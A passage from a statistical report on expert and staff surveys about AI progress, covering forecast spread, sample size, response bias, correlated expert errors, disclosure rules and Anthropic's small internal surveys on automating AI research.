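None of the three ranges in the table is a confidence interval. A confidence interval for the median would show how much the 25% might have differed if FRI had recruited other experts from the same population. It would narrow as the panel grew, whereas the ranges in the table would stay the same if the panel were ten times as large with the same mix of views. Only the pooled range gives a probability for the outcome, and that probability is only as accurate as the experts' beliefs.

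The ranges are similar here, so a journalist could swap one for another without anyone noticing. They are also similar for work hours in 2030 (9–30%, 9–28% and 7.3–34.6%). On both questions, disagreement between forecasters is about as large as the doubt within each. A publisher who prints a range without saying which one it is will mislead readers more on questions where the ranges differ.

How much the spread appears to grow over time also depends on the unit. The pooled IQR for drug sales was 1.1–6.8% for 2027 and 2.4–15.7% for 2030. The range is about eight times as wide for 2040 as for 2027 in percentage points, but it hardly changes as a ratio, since the upper end is a little over six times the lower end for 2027, 2030 and 2040.

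### Economists mostly doubt their own forecasts

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, applied the same method to a different subject and got a very different split. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, along with AI professionals, superforecasters and members of the public. Respondents gave a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile for the main economic outcomes. The table shows how much of the variance in the economists' forecasts came from each forecaster's own uncertainty.

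| Outcome | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 84% | 80% |
| Labour force participation | 88% | 60% |
| Median household income | 93% | 68% |
| Unemployment | 84% | 75% |
| Wealth share of the richest tenth | 86% | 81% |

By comparison, the within-forecaster share in LEAP was 41% for drug sales in 2030. The most likely reason for the difference is that economists have decades of data on GDP growth and start from the same recent average of about 2.4% a year, while no such record exists for AI-discovered drugs. Half of the economists gave median forecasts of GDP growth between 2.0% and 3.0% for the years to 2030.

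Differences in method may account for some of the contrast. Karger and colleagues also asked for forecasts that assumed rapid AI progress, and for the probability of such progress. From these they worked out what each person must believe about slower progress. The resulting variance was negative, which is impossible, for 11% to 21% of the economists' distributions, depending on the question and year. Either the person's overall forecast was too narrow to include the rapid scenario they had described, or the fitted curve was a poor match. Karger and colleagues removed these distributions, which may have raised the within-forecaster share, since overly narrow forecasts are one cause of negative variance.

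The within-forecaster share falls between 2030 and 2050 on all five outcomes, but the economists did not become more certain. For labour force participation (the share of adults who work or are looking for work), the variance within forecasters roughly doubled, while the variance between them rose almost tenfold. The median forecast does not reflect either increase, as it fell only from 61.0% to 58.3% over the same twenty years.

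Karger and colleagues also split the variance by scenario to find out what the economists disagree about. For GDP growth in 2030, disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario made up 16.1% of the total variance, and disagreement about which scenario would occur made up 0.3%. They conclude that economists disagree mainly about the economic effects of capable AI and much less about how fast AI will improve.

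The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the two percentages suggest. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people could picture different capabilities under the same label, and the calculation would then count their disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, which hides much of the economists' disagreement about the probability of slow progress (IQR 17% to 60%).

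The choice of range affects how much spread this study reports. Its charts of GDP growth shade between the median 10th percentile and the median 90th percentile, which for 2030 runs from 1.0% to 4.0%. The range between the pooled distribution's 10th and 90th percentiles is nearly a percentage point wider, from 0.7% to 4.6%. Karger and colleagues use the narrower band for their main results because they regard each person's percentiles as noisy estimates, and taking the median filters out some of the noise. They use the pooled distribution to show disagreement.

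### Disagreement as a substitute for uncertainty

Many surveys ask for only one number per person, so their publishers can report how much forecasters disagree but not how unsure each one is. Even LEAP sometimes does this. For the growth in white-collar jobs from 2025 to the end of 2030, Murphy and colleagues report a median of 2% and an IQR of −4% to 5%, with no figure for how unsure the individual experts were. The IQR shows only how much the experts' answers differed, so it doesn't measure how uncertain the future is.

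Economists have studied for decades whether disagreement between forecasters can stand in for the doubt within each, using surveys that collect both a point estimate and a probability distribution from each respondent. Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, compared the two in an American survey of forecasts of inflation and growth in gross national product. They defined consensus as agreement among point predictions, and uncertainty as the spread of each person's probabilities. On average the point predictions were close to the centres of the distributions, but the standard deviation of the point predictions tended to be smaller than the uncertainty people stated.

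Even if disagreement between forecasters understates their uncertainty, it could still be a useful measure provided the two rise and fall together. Rich and Tracy of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found "little co-movement between uncertainty and disagreement" in the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. In a Bank of England survey, Boero, Smith and Wallis found that stated uncertainty differed a great deal between forecasters, and that those who were less sure than their colleagues tended to remain so. This may help to explain Rich and Tracy's result. If uncertainty is partly a personal trait, average stated uncertainty can change when different people respond, even if no one changes their mind.

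A theoretical result also counts against the shortcut. Knüppel and Krüger (2021) show that, under assumptions that include normally distributed variables, disagreement within a pool does not help predict the size of its squared errors. Those assumptions fit inflation better than they fit the arrival date of a technology, where distributions have long tails.

Rich and Tracy also found that respondents who disagreed more with the group made worse forecasts and revised them by larger amounts. The link between disagreement and accuracy was more robust than the link between stated uncertainty and accuracy. A forecaster's distance from the group may therefore be a sign that their forecasts are less accurate, even if the group's overall spread is a poor guide to how uncertain its members are.

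For AI forecasts, no fixed multiplier would convert disagreement between forecasters into the uncertainty within each forecast. The variance within individual forecasts was about five times the variance between forecasters for GDP growth in 2030, one and a half times for labour force participation in 2050, and 0.7 times for AI-discovered drugs in 2030. Someone who saw only the medians could not have known which multiplier to apply.

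Disagreement does, however, set a minimum for how wrong the forecasters will be. Whatever the outcome y, their average squared error equals the squared error of the group's mean plus the disagreement:

[(y − μ₁)² + … + (y − μₙ)²] / n = (y − μ)² + disagreement

The three forecasters with means of 20, 40 and 60 will have an average squared error of at least 267, even if the outcome is exactly 40. Their stated standard deviations of 10 imply an average squared error of only 100. This could be bad luck on one question, but over many questions, if forecasters judge their own uncertainty correctly, the variance between their means can't be larger on average than the variance they state. The two would be equal only if the group's mean were right every time.

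LEAP's overall split of 51% to 49% is already at that limit, and the split for drug sales in 2027 and 2030 was 59% to 41%. This suggests that many of the experts gave ranges that were too narrow, though that conclusion may not hold if their distributions have thicker tails than the fitted curves allow. A panel that collects percentiles can run this check before any questions resolve.

### When the answers form two camps

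An IQR shows where the middle half of the answers begins and ends, but not how the answers are distributed between those points. Suppose 100 people estimate the probability of an event, and half answer 5% while the other half answer 95%. The median, taken as the midpoint of the two central answers, is 50%, and the IQR is 5% to 95%. If instead 25 people answer 5%, 25 answer 95%, and the other 50 are spread evenly in between, the median is still 50% and the IQR is practically the same, even though half the group now holds intermediate views.

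The 2023 ESPAI answers on FAOL for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and 100%, so they look more like the group with two camps. A reader would learn more from two shares, such as the percentages who answered below 10% and above 90%, than from a median or a mean.

The IQR can exclude a smaller camp entirely. If 80 people answer 5% and 20 answer 95%, the median and both ends of the IQR are 5%, which looks like unanimity even though the standard deviation is 36 percentage points. Murphy and colleagues plot the 10th and 90th percentiles of the experts' medians as well as the 25th and 75th, and in this example the 90th percentile would be 95%. These wider percentiles would still exclude a camp with less than a tenth of the respondents.

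Splitting the variance doesn't show whether forecasters fall into camps either, because many different sets of means have the same variance. Three forecasters with means of 20, 40 and 60 have a between-forecaster variance of 267, and so do two equal camps with means of about 24 and 56.

It also matters whether the opposing views belong to different people or to the same person. Suppose a benchmark score will end up at either 20 or 80, depending on whether present methods keep working. The pooled distribution is the same, with a variance of 900, whether half the experts are certain of 20 and half are certain of 80, or every expert gives the two outcomes equal odds. In the first case all of the variance is disagreement between experts, and in the second it is all uncertainty within each expert. One LEAP respondent described "the ambivalence I feel between competing narratives", one in which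 AI is overhyped and one in which it changes the course of history. A smooth curve fitted to three percentiles would probably show such a belief as one wide hump instead of two peaks.

The simplest remedy is to show all the answers. Karger and colleagues print a histogram of the probabilities that each group gave to each scenario, with the quartiles marked. Murphy and colleagues report with their FrontierMath forecast that 23% of the experts gave a median of 90% or more for 2030. This figure is the average of the share who answered at least 90% and the share who answered more than 90%. Publishers can also release the individual answers, as the organisers of the American and European surveys of professional forecasters do. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022), in *Surveys of Professionals*, call the combination of point forecasts, probability distributions and public data a distinguishing feature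 of those two surveys.

### Question wording, which no spread contains

Every measure of spread so far assumes that respondents understood the question in the same way. When FRI asked what percentage of weekly instructional hours American pupils would spend using AI tutoring or teaching tools, it found that forecasters had interpreted the question in opposing ways. A chart of their answers would have presented this difference in interpretation as disagreement about AI use in schools. Murphy and colleagues left the question out of their analysis.

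Another LEAP question, which stayed in the report, asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The report at first presented the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. These quantities differ, since someone who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argues that many respondents probably misread the question because it was long and complex and didn't remind them what to estimate. The LEAP team changed the report's wording but maintained that its main findings stood. The IQR for the rapid scenario was 10% to 30%, but that range doesn't show how many respondents estimated the panel's answers and how many estimated the scenario's probability.

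An influence that pushes everyone in the same direction is harder to spot, because it moves the median but may not change the spread. Respondents to the LEAP question on work hours saw a starting value of 2% for the share of hours already assisted by generative AI. A later version of the underlying study estimated that share at between 1.6% and 6.6%. If the low starting value pulled the forecasts down, it did so for the whole panel. Karger and colleagues say that their own survey's interface, which displayed historical data prominently, may similarly have kept respondents too close to the past.

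In ESPAI, AI Impacts puts different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups, so the effect of wording can be measured directly. In 2023, people asked for the probability of HLMI by a fixed year put even odds 20 years later than people asked for the year at which HLMI would reach a fixed probability. Random assignment makes it very unlikely that the first group contained more sceptics. AI Impacts merged the two groups, so the published curve treats the gap as disagreement between people. If AI Impacts had used only one version, the curve would not have included the gap, and the date for even odds would have depended on which version it chose.

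The choice of milestone matters even more. In the latest wave, respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. FAOL should then arrive no later than HLMI, yet respondents put it 56 years later. That gap is also large compared with the change since 2023, when the dates were 2047 and 2116. The HLMI date moved five years earlier, which is less than a tenth of the gap between the two questions.

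In the 2023 results, the spread around the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) did not extend as late as the 50% date for full automation of labor (FAOL). The HLMI curve reached 80%, the late end of that spread, six years before the FAOL curve reached 50%. If AI Impacts had asked only about HLMI, it would have published the same HLMI date with the same wide range, and readers would not have seen the later FAOL date.

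## How the number of respondents affects an aggregate

More respondents would not have closed the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates, because the gap comes from the questions, not from which experts happened to answer. A larger random sample brings the published median closer to the median the organisers would get if every member of the group answered. The more the experts make the same mistakes, the less a larger sample brings the median closer to what eventually happens.

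### A confidence interval from ranked answers

Suppose organisers pick five AI researchers at random from a large group and ask each for a date. Half of the group would give a date before the group's median and half a date after it, so each answer is equally likely to fall on either side. The range from the earliest to the latest answer contains the group's median unless all five answers fall on the same side, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%. The range therefore contains the median 93.75% of the time.

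That range is a confidence interval for the median. Its coverage doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, so a long tail of late dates doesn't lower it. If several people give the same round number, the coverage is at least as high.

With more respondents, the outermost answers can be left out. In a sample of n, the chance that exactly k answers lie below the group's median is

P(k) = C(n, k) / 2ⁿ

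where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. With 18 respondents, the interval from the 5th to the 14th ranked answer fails only if four or fewer answers lie below the median, or four or fewer lie above it. Of the 262,144 equally likely patterns, 4,048 have four or fewer below, which is 1.5%, and the other side is the same. The interval covers the group's median about 97% of the time.

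For large samples, the 95% confidence interval for the median extends about 98/√n percentile points on either side of the sample median. With 100 respondents, it runs from the 40th to the 60th percentile of the answers, and halving its width requires four times as many respondents. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest wave. If everyone in each wave answered a question, the interval would extend about 5, 4, 2 and 2.5 points either way, respectively. Many questions had fewer answers. In 2023, each of 39 questions about specific tasks, such as folding laundry, received around 250, so the interval would extend about 6 points either way.

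This interval is easy to confuse with the IQR, which does not narrow as the sample grows. In the earlier list of seven invented dates, the range from 2031 to 2070 is the IQR under one convention and also an 87.5% confidence interval for the group's median. With 700 answers spread similarly, even a 95% confidence interval would run only from about the 46th to the 54th percentile.

A narrow interval in percentile points can still matter when answers bunch at round numbers, as the risk estimates in the latest ESPAI do. Portfolio counts 1,489 answers to the three versions of the extinction question, so the interval for the median starts at about the 47.5th percentile. Only 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the answer at that percentile is below 10%. Even if the respondents were a perfect random sample, the true group median could still be below 10%.

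The HLMI date comes from an average of curves, so the ranking method doesn't apply to it, but its sampling error is small too. Each person's probability for a given year lies between 0 and 1, so the standard deviation can't exceed 0.5. With the 1,714 people who answered in 2023, the standard error of the average is at most 0.5/√1714, or 1.2 percentage points. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) draws a 95% confidence interval around the curve and explains that it is thinner than in 2022 because the sample was larger, not because respondents' predictions had converged.

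### Quartiles need more answers

A small sample can easily include nobody below the group's 25th percentile. With five respondents, the chance of that is 0.75⁵, or 24%, and the range from the lowest to the highest answer includes that percentile only about 76% of the time. For this range to have a 95% chance of including the group's median, a survey needs 6 respondents. It needs 11 for either the 25th or the 75th percentile, 13 for both at once, and 29 for the 10th percentile.

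In larger samples, the median is more stable than the quartiles because answers are usually densest near the middle. A shift of a few ranks therefore changes the median only a little but can move a quartile a long way. If the answers follow a bell curve, a quartile needs about 18% more respondents than the median for the same precision, and the 10th percentile needs about 86% more. For arrival dates, the upper quartile is less stable than the lower one because the late answers are further apart. In the list of seven dates, the neighbours of the median are 6 and 7 years away from it, while the neighbours of 2070, the upper quartile, are 23 and 50 years away. Enough answers for a stable median may therefore be too few for a stable IQR.

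### When respondents are not a random sample

The coin-toss argument assumes that people above and below the group's median are equally likely to be in the sample. Suppose instead that 12% of the researchers with above-median risk estimates reply to a survey, and 8% of those with below-median estimates. The overall response rate is 10%, about the same as in the latest ESPAI, but 60% of the respondents come from the upper half. The sample median then falls near the 58th percentile of the whole group, and inviting more people doesn't correct this.

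In this situation, a larger sample makes the confidence interval less trustworthy. With 18 respondents, the range from the 5th-lowest to the 14th-lowest answer is wide enough to cover the group's median about 90% of the time. With 2,000, the 95% interval is narrow and in the wrong place, so it almost never covers that median.

How far could a 10% response rate mislead? For an average, the error is

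(1 − response rate) × (respondents' mean − non-respondents' mean)

If the 90% of invited experts who did not reply would have given risk estimates five points lower on average than those who did, the published mean is 4.5 points too high. When fewer than half reply, the median for the whole group could be anywhere on the scale, because the non-respondents are the majority. Any confidence in the result has to come from evidence about who replied and why.

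AI Impacts has collected some of that evidence for the 2023 survey, which drew 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses, or 15%. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% but predicted a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A low response rate is normal for such a large mailing, but it could still bias the results.

Scientific American published criticism that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. AI Impacts replies that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the last page, so few can have left in protest at the questions about extinction. The median risk was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that respondents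 who were already very worried about AI did not produce the 5% figure, but it is weaker evidence about the non-respondents, because the people who had thought little about the subject also chose to reply.

Some groups are known to have replied less often than others. Women replied at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. They made up only about a tenth of the people invited, so correcting for this would raise their share of the sample by roughly three percentage points and could move a median only slightly. People with a first degree from Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate. They expected HLMI earlier and gave higher median risks, so correcting for their lower response rate would shift the results towards earlier HLMI and higher risk.

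Even a 100% response rate would not fix the thin coverage of frontier companies, because researchers who no longer publish at the survey's six venues are not invited. The effect on the median depends on what share of "AI experts" these people should make up. If they should be a tenth of the group, are entirely missing, and would all give earlier dates than the current median, adding them would move the median modestly, to about the 44th percentile of the existing answers. But a reader who wants to know what people with access to unreleased models expect needs a separate sample of those people, because a median of all authors would mostly reflect everyone else's answers.

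### Errors that experts share

Averaging helps because optimistic and pessimistic judgements offset each other, which *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) describes as an error-correction process. But averaging does not remove an error that everyone makes in the same direction. Cooke (2025) points out in *Wisdom or Madness* that experts on a panel have similar training, follow the same literature and often know each other.

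The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose each expert's error averages zero over many questions and has variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one person's error reveals nothing about another's, and 1 means that everyone makes the same error. Squaring the average of n errors gives n squared terms, each with expected value σ², and n(n − 1) cross terms, each with expected value ρσ². Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average error:

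σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows. The first, ρσ², is the part of the error that the experts share.

In the table, experts forecast a benchmark score with a typical error (the square root of the variance) of 10 points, and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.4. The last column shows how many fully independent experts would produce an average as accurate as that of n correlated experts, which is n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. This measure appears in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* and comes from work by Clemen and Winkler on what a decision-maker gains by consulting experts whose errors overlap.

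| Experts | Typical error if independent | Typical error if ρ = 0.4 | Equivalent independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| 300 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 2.5 |

Averaging the forecasts of any number of experts whose errors have correlation ρ is no more accurate than averaging those of 1/ρ independent experts, here 2.5. The median's typical error has the same lower limit as the mean's. If the errors are normally distributed, the median approaches that limit slightly more slowly, with a typical error of 7.6 for five people and 6.7 for twenty.

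The bottom row shows a large difference between the two meanings of accuracy. If the 300 experts are a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the mean of the whole group extends less than one point either way. But that mean is still typically 6.3 points from the eventual score, and readers can't tell this from the spread of the answers.

Including experts who think differently can therefore reduce an aggregate's error more than including more experts. Five experts with a correlation of 0.2 have a typical error of 6.0 points, which is lower than that of 300 experts with a correlation of 0.4, provided that the five are individually as accurate.

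A correlation of 0.4 is close to the average of 0.39 that Cooke found between experts in 40 panels of at least ten experts each. The panels included 698 experts and covered 586 quantities whose true values later became known. For each forecast, Cooke recorded the percentile of the expert's own distribution at which the true value fell. The 0.39 is a correlation of these percentiles, not of errors in points, and his examples, such as volcanic eruptions, are far from AI, so the figure for AI panels could be higher or lower.

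Hogarth's 1978 model, which *Why Are Experts Correlated?* also describes, uses a group's size, its members' accuracy and the correlation between their forecasts to predict how strongly the group's average forecast will correlate with outcomes. In this model, large panels are most useful when their members' forecasts are weakly correlated. If the correlation between forecasts is 0.4, the average of ten experts achieves 93% of the correlation with outcomes that an unlimited number could achieve. If it is 0.1, ten experts achieve only 73%, and it takes 60 to reach 93%.

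A larger group can do worse on yes-or-no questions decided by majority vote. The Santa Fe Institute describes a model in which experts face mostly easy questions and a few hard ones, and small groups are more accurate than large ones. Suppose each expert is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 40% of the time on hard ones. A group of five gets 99% of the easy questions and 32% of the hard ones. A group of 101 gets almost all of the easy questions but only about 2% of the hard ones, because most experts are wrong on hard questions and a larger sample is more likely to reflect that. If one question in ten is hard, the small group is right 92% of the time overall and the large group 90%. A panel that publishes an average probability still includes the minority's view, which a majority vote discards.

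### What happened when crowds grew

American football offers a simple test because hundreds of games are played every season. Overcoming Bias' *How and When to Listen to the Crowd* describes a contest in which thousands of people estimated the probabilities of the results. Individuals and pairs had negative scores on average, while groups of three or more had positive scores that rose quickly with group size.

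Two analyses of Metaculus come closer to AI forecasting. Both use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), where lower is better. Rethink Priorities' *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, by Charles Dillon, covers 626 resolved yes-or-no questions. Dillon took the community median a quarter of the way through each question's life and compared questions with different numbers of forecasters. Each doubling of the number of forecasters was associated with a Brier score 0.012 lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.026 lower to 0.002 higher, so the data are also compatible with no effect. If the estimate is right, going from 8 forecasters to 128 improves the Brier score about as much as going from perfectly calibrated forecasts of 73% to perfectly calibrated forecasts of 82%.

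Questions with many forecasters may be easier, so Dillon also followed 163 questions as their crowds grew. The average score improved from 0.236 with two forecasters to 0.197 with eight, 0.193 with sixteen and 0.179 with thirty-two, though part of the improvement may reflect news that arrived in the meantime. He concluded that he would trust a forecast from 10 people about as much as one from 30. The IQR stayed at about 21 percentage points between 8 and 32 forecasters, so larger crowds did not agree more.

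The other analysis, *More Is Probably More* (nikos, 2023), varied the number of forecasters on the same question. It used questions with at least 150 early forecasters, drew 5,000 random samples of each size from each question's forecasters, and scored the resulting community predictions. Larger samples scored better on average. Scores also became much steadier as samples grew to about 30 forecasters, with little change after that.

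The formula for correlated errors implies that each doubling of the crowd brings half the improvement of the one before, but nikos found that going from 100 to 200 forecasters improved the score by almost as large a percentage as going from 10 to 20. Part of the reason is probably that small samples often missed the newest forecasts, which tend to be better informed, so adding people also added information. Because of this, nikos warns, the analysis probably overstates the gain. The added forecasters were also of the same kind as those already present, whereas a recruitment drive might attract a different kind.

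AI milestone questions were among the most popular in Dillon's data, but neither analysis gives a separate result for them. Both also leave out long-range questions. Dillon excluded forecasts more than a year ahead because he had earlier found Metaculus poorly calibrated on them, and most forecasts of HLMI or AGI have much longer horizons.

Among Cooke's panels, however, the larger ones had slightly larger errors. He measured the error of each panel's average estimate as a proportion of the true value. This measure is fragile because a few enormous misses dominate it, including one average that was wrong by a factor of about 100 million. The panels also dealt with different subjects, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

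The method of combining the answers made a far bigger difference. Cooke cites an earlier comparison of 49 panels in which averaging the experts' medians gave a mean error of 1,472 times the true value. Combining their full distributions with equal weights and taking the median reduced the error to 3.8 times the true value, and giving more weight to experts who had done well on test questions reduced it to 2.2 times.

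## Minimum respondent counts as a publication rule

A minimum respondent count keeps an aggregate unpublished until enough people have answered. This can make published aggregates more reliable, since a median of four answers could easily have come out differently with four other experts. It can also protect confidentiality, because readers can sometimes work out one person's answer from the summary of a small group.

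Reliable estimates usually require more respondents than confidentiality does. To protect individuals, statistical agencies usually set a minimum between 3 and 11. But if 5 of 10 randomly chosen experts say yes, the share among all experts could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%, so a group large enough to protect its members can still be too small for a reliable estimate. Conversely, if all ten safety researchers at a company answer, the result has no sampling error, but colleagues can probably guess who gave the highest estimate of risk.

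### How a summary gives answers away

Suppose five employees estimate the chance that a model could do their jobs within a year, and the company publishes a minimum of 2%, a lower quartile of 5%, a median of 10%, an upper quartile of 40% and a maximum of 90%. One common convention takes the second and fourth of five answers as the quartiles, in which case the company has published every answer. Another convention puts the lower quartile halfway between the first and second answers and the upper quartile halfway between the fourth and fifth, but readers can still calculate the second and fourth answers using the minimum and maximum. Even without names, a colleague who has heard the five talk about AI may well know who answered 90%.

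Two published means can reveal one person's answer. Suppose twelve people give an average of 30%. One of them leaves, the other eleven repeat their answers, and the average falls to 25%. The total has fallen from 12 × 30 = 360 to 11 × 25 = 275, so the person who left had answered 85%. The same subtraction works when a publisher prints one mean for a whole team and another for "everyone except managers", if the team has only one manager.

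A minimum count doesn't prevent this, because groups of 300 and 299 would both pass and still differ by one person. Rounding both means to whole percentage points helps more. The subtraction then narrows the missing answer only to between 73.5% and 96.5% with twelve and eleven people, and doesn't narrow it at all with 300 and 299.

Background questions make people easier to identify. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, a staff questionnaire, asks for the respondent's team, number of direct reports and start date. Few employees share all three, so a detailed breakdown could expose individuals even in a large survey. No minimum count protects respondents who all give the same answer, since reporting that all 40 members of a team answered "no" reveals each member's answer.

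Confidentiality also affects how honest the answers are. Dean Croushore, in *Introducing: The Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1993), explains that the American survey keeps its economists anonymous so that they can state what they believe even when it contradicts their firm's official forecast. AI company staff who think their employer's newest model is dangerous have at least as much reason to want anonymity.

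### Minimums in other fields

Disclosure rules in official statistics tend to set low minimum respondent counts. Some US agencies require at least three respondents behind each figure in a table, and others require five. Two is too few because each respondent could subtract their own answer from the total and learn the other's. The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services are stricter and do not allow researchers to publish patient counts from 1 to 10, or percentages that would let a reader calculate such a count. European guidelines for checking research output recommend at least ten people behind a figure, and generally rule out publishing the lowest and highest values, each of which usually comes from one person.

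The US National Center for Health Statistics considers a percentage reliable enough to publish only if it is based on at least 30 respondents and its 95% confidence interval is narrow enough (*Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, 2017). The Center withholds the percentage if the interval is 30 or more percentage points wide and publishes it if the interval is no more than 5 points wide. For widths in between, it withholds the percentage if the interval is wider than 130% of the estimate.

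Thirty respondents are often too few to pass the second test. If 15 of 30 people say yes, the interval runs from 31% to 69%, and the Center would withhold the result. No single minimum can guarantee a reliable percentage, because the number of respondents required depends on the share. Passing takes nearly 50 respondents for a share of 50% and a little over 200 for a share of 5%, since an interval of a given width matters more when the estimate is small.

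Structured expert elicitation, in which a facilitator collects probability judgements from a panel of specialists, works with far fewer people. In *A route to more tractable expert advice* (2010), Willy Aspinall recommends 8 to 15 experts because, in his experience, a larger panel costs more without changing the findings much, as one would expect if the experts' errors overlap. His number is a guide for recruiting a panel, though, and a rule that assumes random sampling is less useful when organisers choose their experts carefully.

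Surveys of professional economic forecasters mostly avoid the question of how many respondents are enough to publish. The American and European surveys release individual answers under code numbers, so readers can count the respondents and judge the spread. Metaculus hides the crowd's estimate for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't influence the later ones.

Neither ESPAI nor LEAP appears to state a minimum number of respondents, and no AI developer seems to have published one. This hardly matters for the main ESPAI and LEAP results, which have hundreds of respondents, but it matters more for AI companies' surveys of their own staff.

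### Sixteen and eighteen employees

Anthropic (2026) surveyed 16 of its technical employees for the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks. It asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work through long tasks). Anthropic used the answers to help decide whether the model had crossed a threshold in the company's safety policy. The answers mattered a lot because the model had already passed most of the automated tests that Anthropic had used to rule that out.

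Eleven of the 16 thought replacement unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic surveyed 18 people for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the company already had such a replacement, and four gave the model a 50% chance of qualifying after three months of work on its scaffolding.

An exact 95% interval shows how imprecise these counts are as estimates for Anthropic's technical staff as a whole. If k of n respondents gave a particular answer, the upper limit is the share p of staff at which a random sample of n would contain k or fewer such people only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the share at which the sample would contain k or more only 2.5% of the time. When k is 0, the upper limit is the p that satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025.

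| Model | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? | Count | Share | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Unlikely within three months | 11 of 16 | 69% | 41% to 89% |
| Opus 4.6 | Likely within three months | 3 of 16 | 19% | 4% to 46% |
| Opus 4.6 | Already possible | 2 of 16 | 13% | 2% to 38% |
| Mythos Preview | Already possible | 1 of 18 | 6% | 0.1% to 27% |
| Mythos Preview | 50% chance within three months | 4 of 18 | 22% | 6% to 48% |

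The health statisticians would withhold every row because both surveys have fewer than 30 respondents. Four of the five intervals are also wider than 30 points, and the width of the interval for 1 of 18 is almost five times the estimate. The surveys also can't show a change between the two models. For Opus 4.6, 5 of 16 respondents (31%, interval 11% to 59%) gave an answer other than "unlikely". For Mythos Preview, 5 of 18 did (28%, interval 10% to 53%), if the one respondent and the four respondents in the second survey were different people.

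These intervals assume random sampling, so they are a best case. Anthropic's earlier surveys concentrated on heavy users of its models, but it broadened the first sample to include people from general research channels and infrastructure roles. It reasoned that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, while light users may not know the model well enough to judge it. A larger sample would not settle which group to survey.

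The published counts for Opus 4.6 were also not final. Anthropic contacted the five people who had not answered "unlikely", some of whose other answers seemed inconsistent. It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In a later risk report, it wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Even if all 16 had said no, the exact interval would extend up to 21% of staff. Bringing that limit below 5% would take 72 people, all answering no.

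The follow-up could also have biased the result in one direction, because Anthropic questioned only the employees whose answers implied higher risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure but thought people might feel less free in a conversation than in a survey. It had a similar concern about the framing of the survey questions, which referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see".

METR considered the small sample a minor issue and the answer options a significant one. The lowest probability a respondent could choose was "<50%", so someone who saw a 1% chance of replacement and someone who saw a 49% chance had to give the same answer. A survey of 1,600 people would have had the same flaw. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting respondents type any percentage, as well as using a larger sample. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests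 and on the absence of credible reports of automated research during the model's months in public use.

### The fourfold productivity figure

Anthropic also asked employees how much more productive the models made them. For Opus 4.6, the 16 respondents gave estimates from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. If only one person answered 700%, the other 15 averaged about 115%, and that one answer raised the mean by nearly 37 percentage points.

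For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a geometric mean "on the order of 4×" relative to working without AI. The system card does not state the number of respondents beside this figure, so a reader could easily assume it came from the 18-person survey a few pages earlier. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026), 130 employees took part and the median was 4×, though Anthropic believes the true figure is somewhat lower.

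A count of 130 respondents would meet most thresholds, but the main criticism is that Anthropic had not said what "productivity uplift" meant. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes this objection in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A fourfold uplift could mean that the company would do equally well if its staff had no AI but worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It could also mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. The second is much easier to achieve, since people with AI take on low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

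Redwood Research uses a simple model to show how much depends on the definition. If staff work L times as fast and the computing power for experiments stays the same, the overall rate of AI progress is multiplied by about

(2/3) × L^0.55 + 1/3

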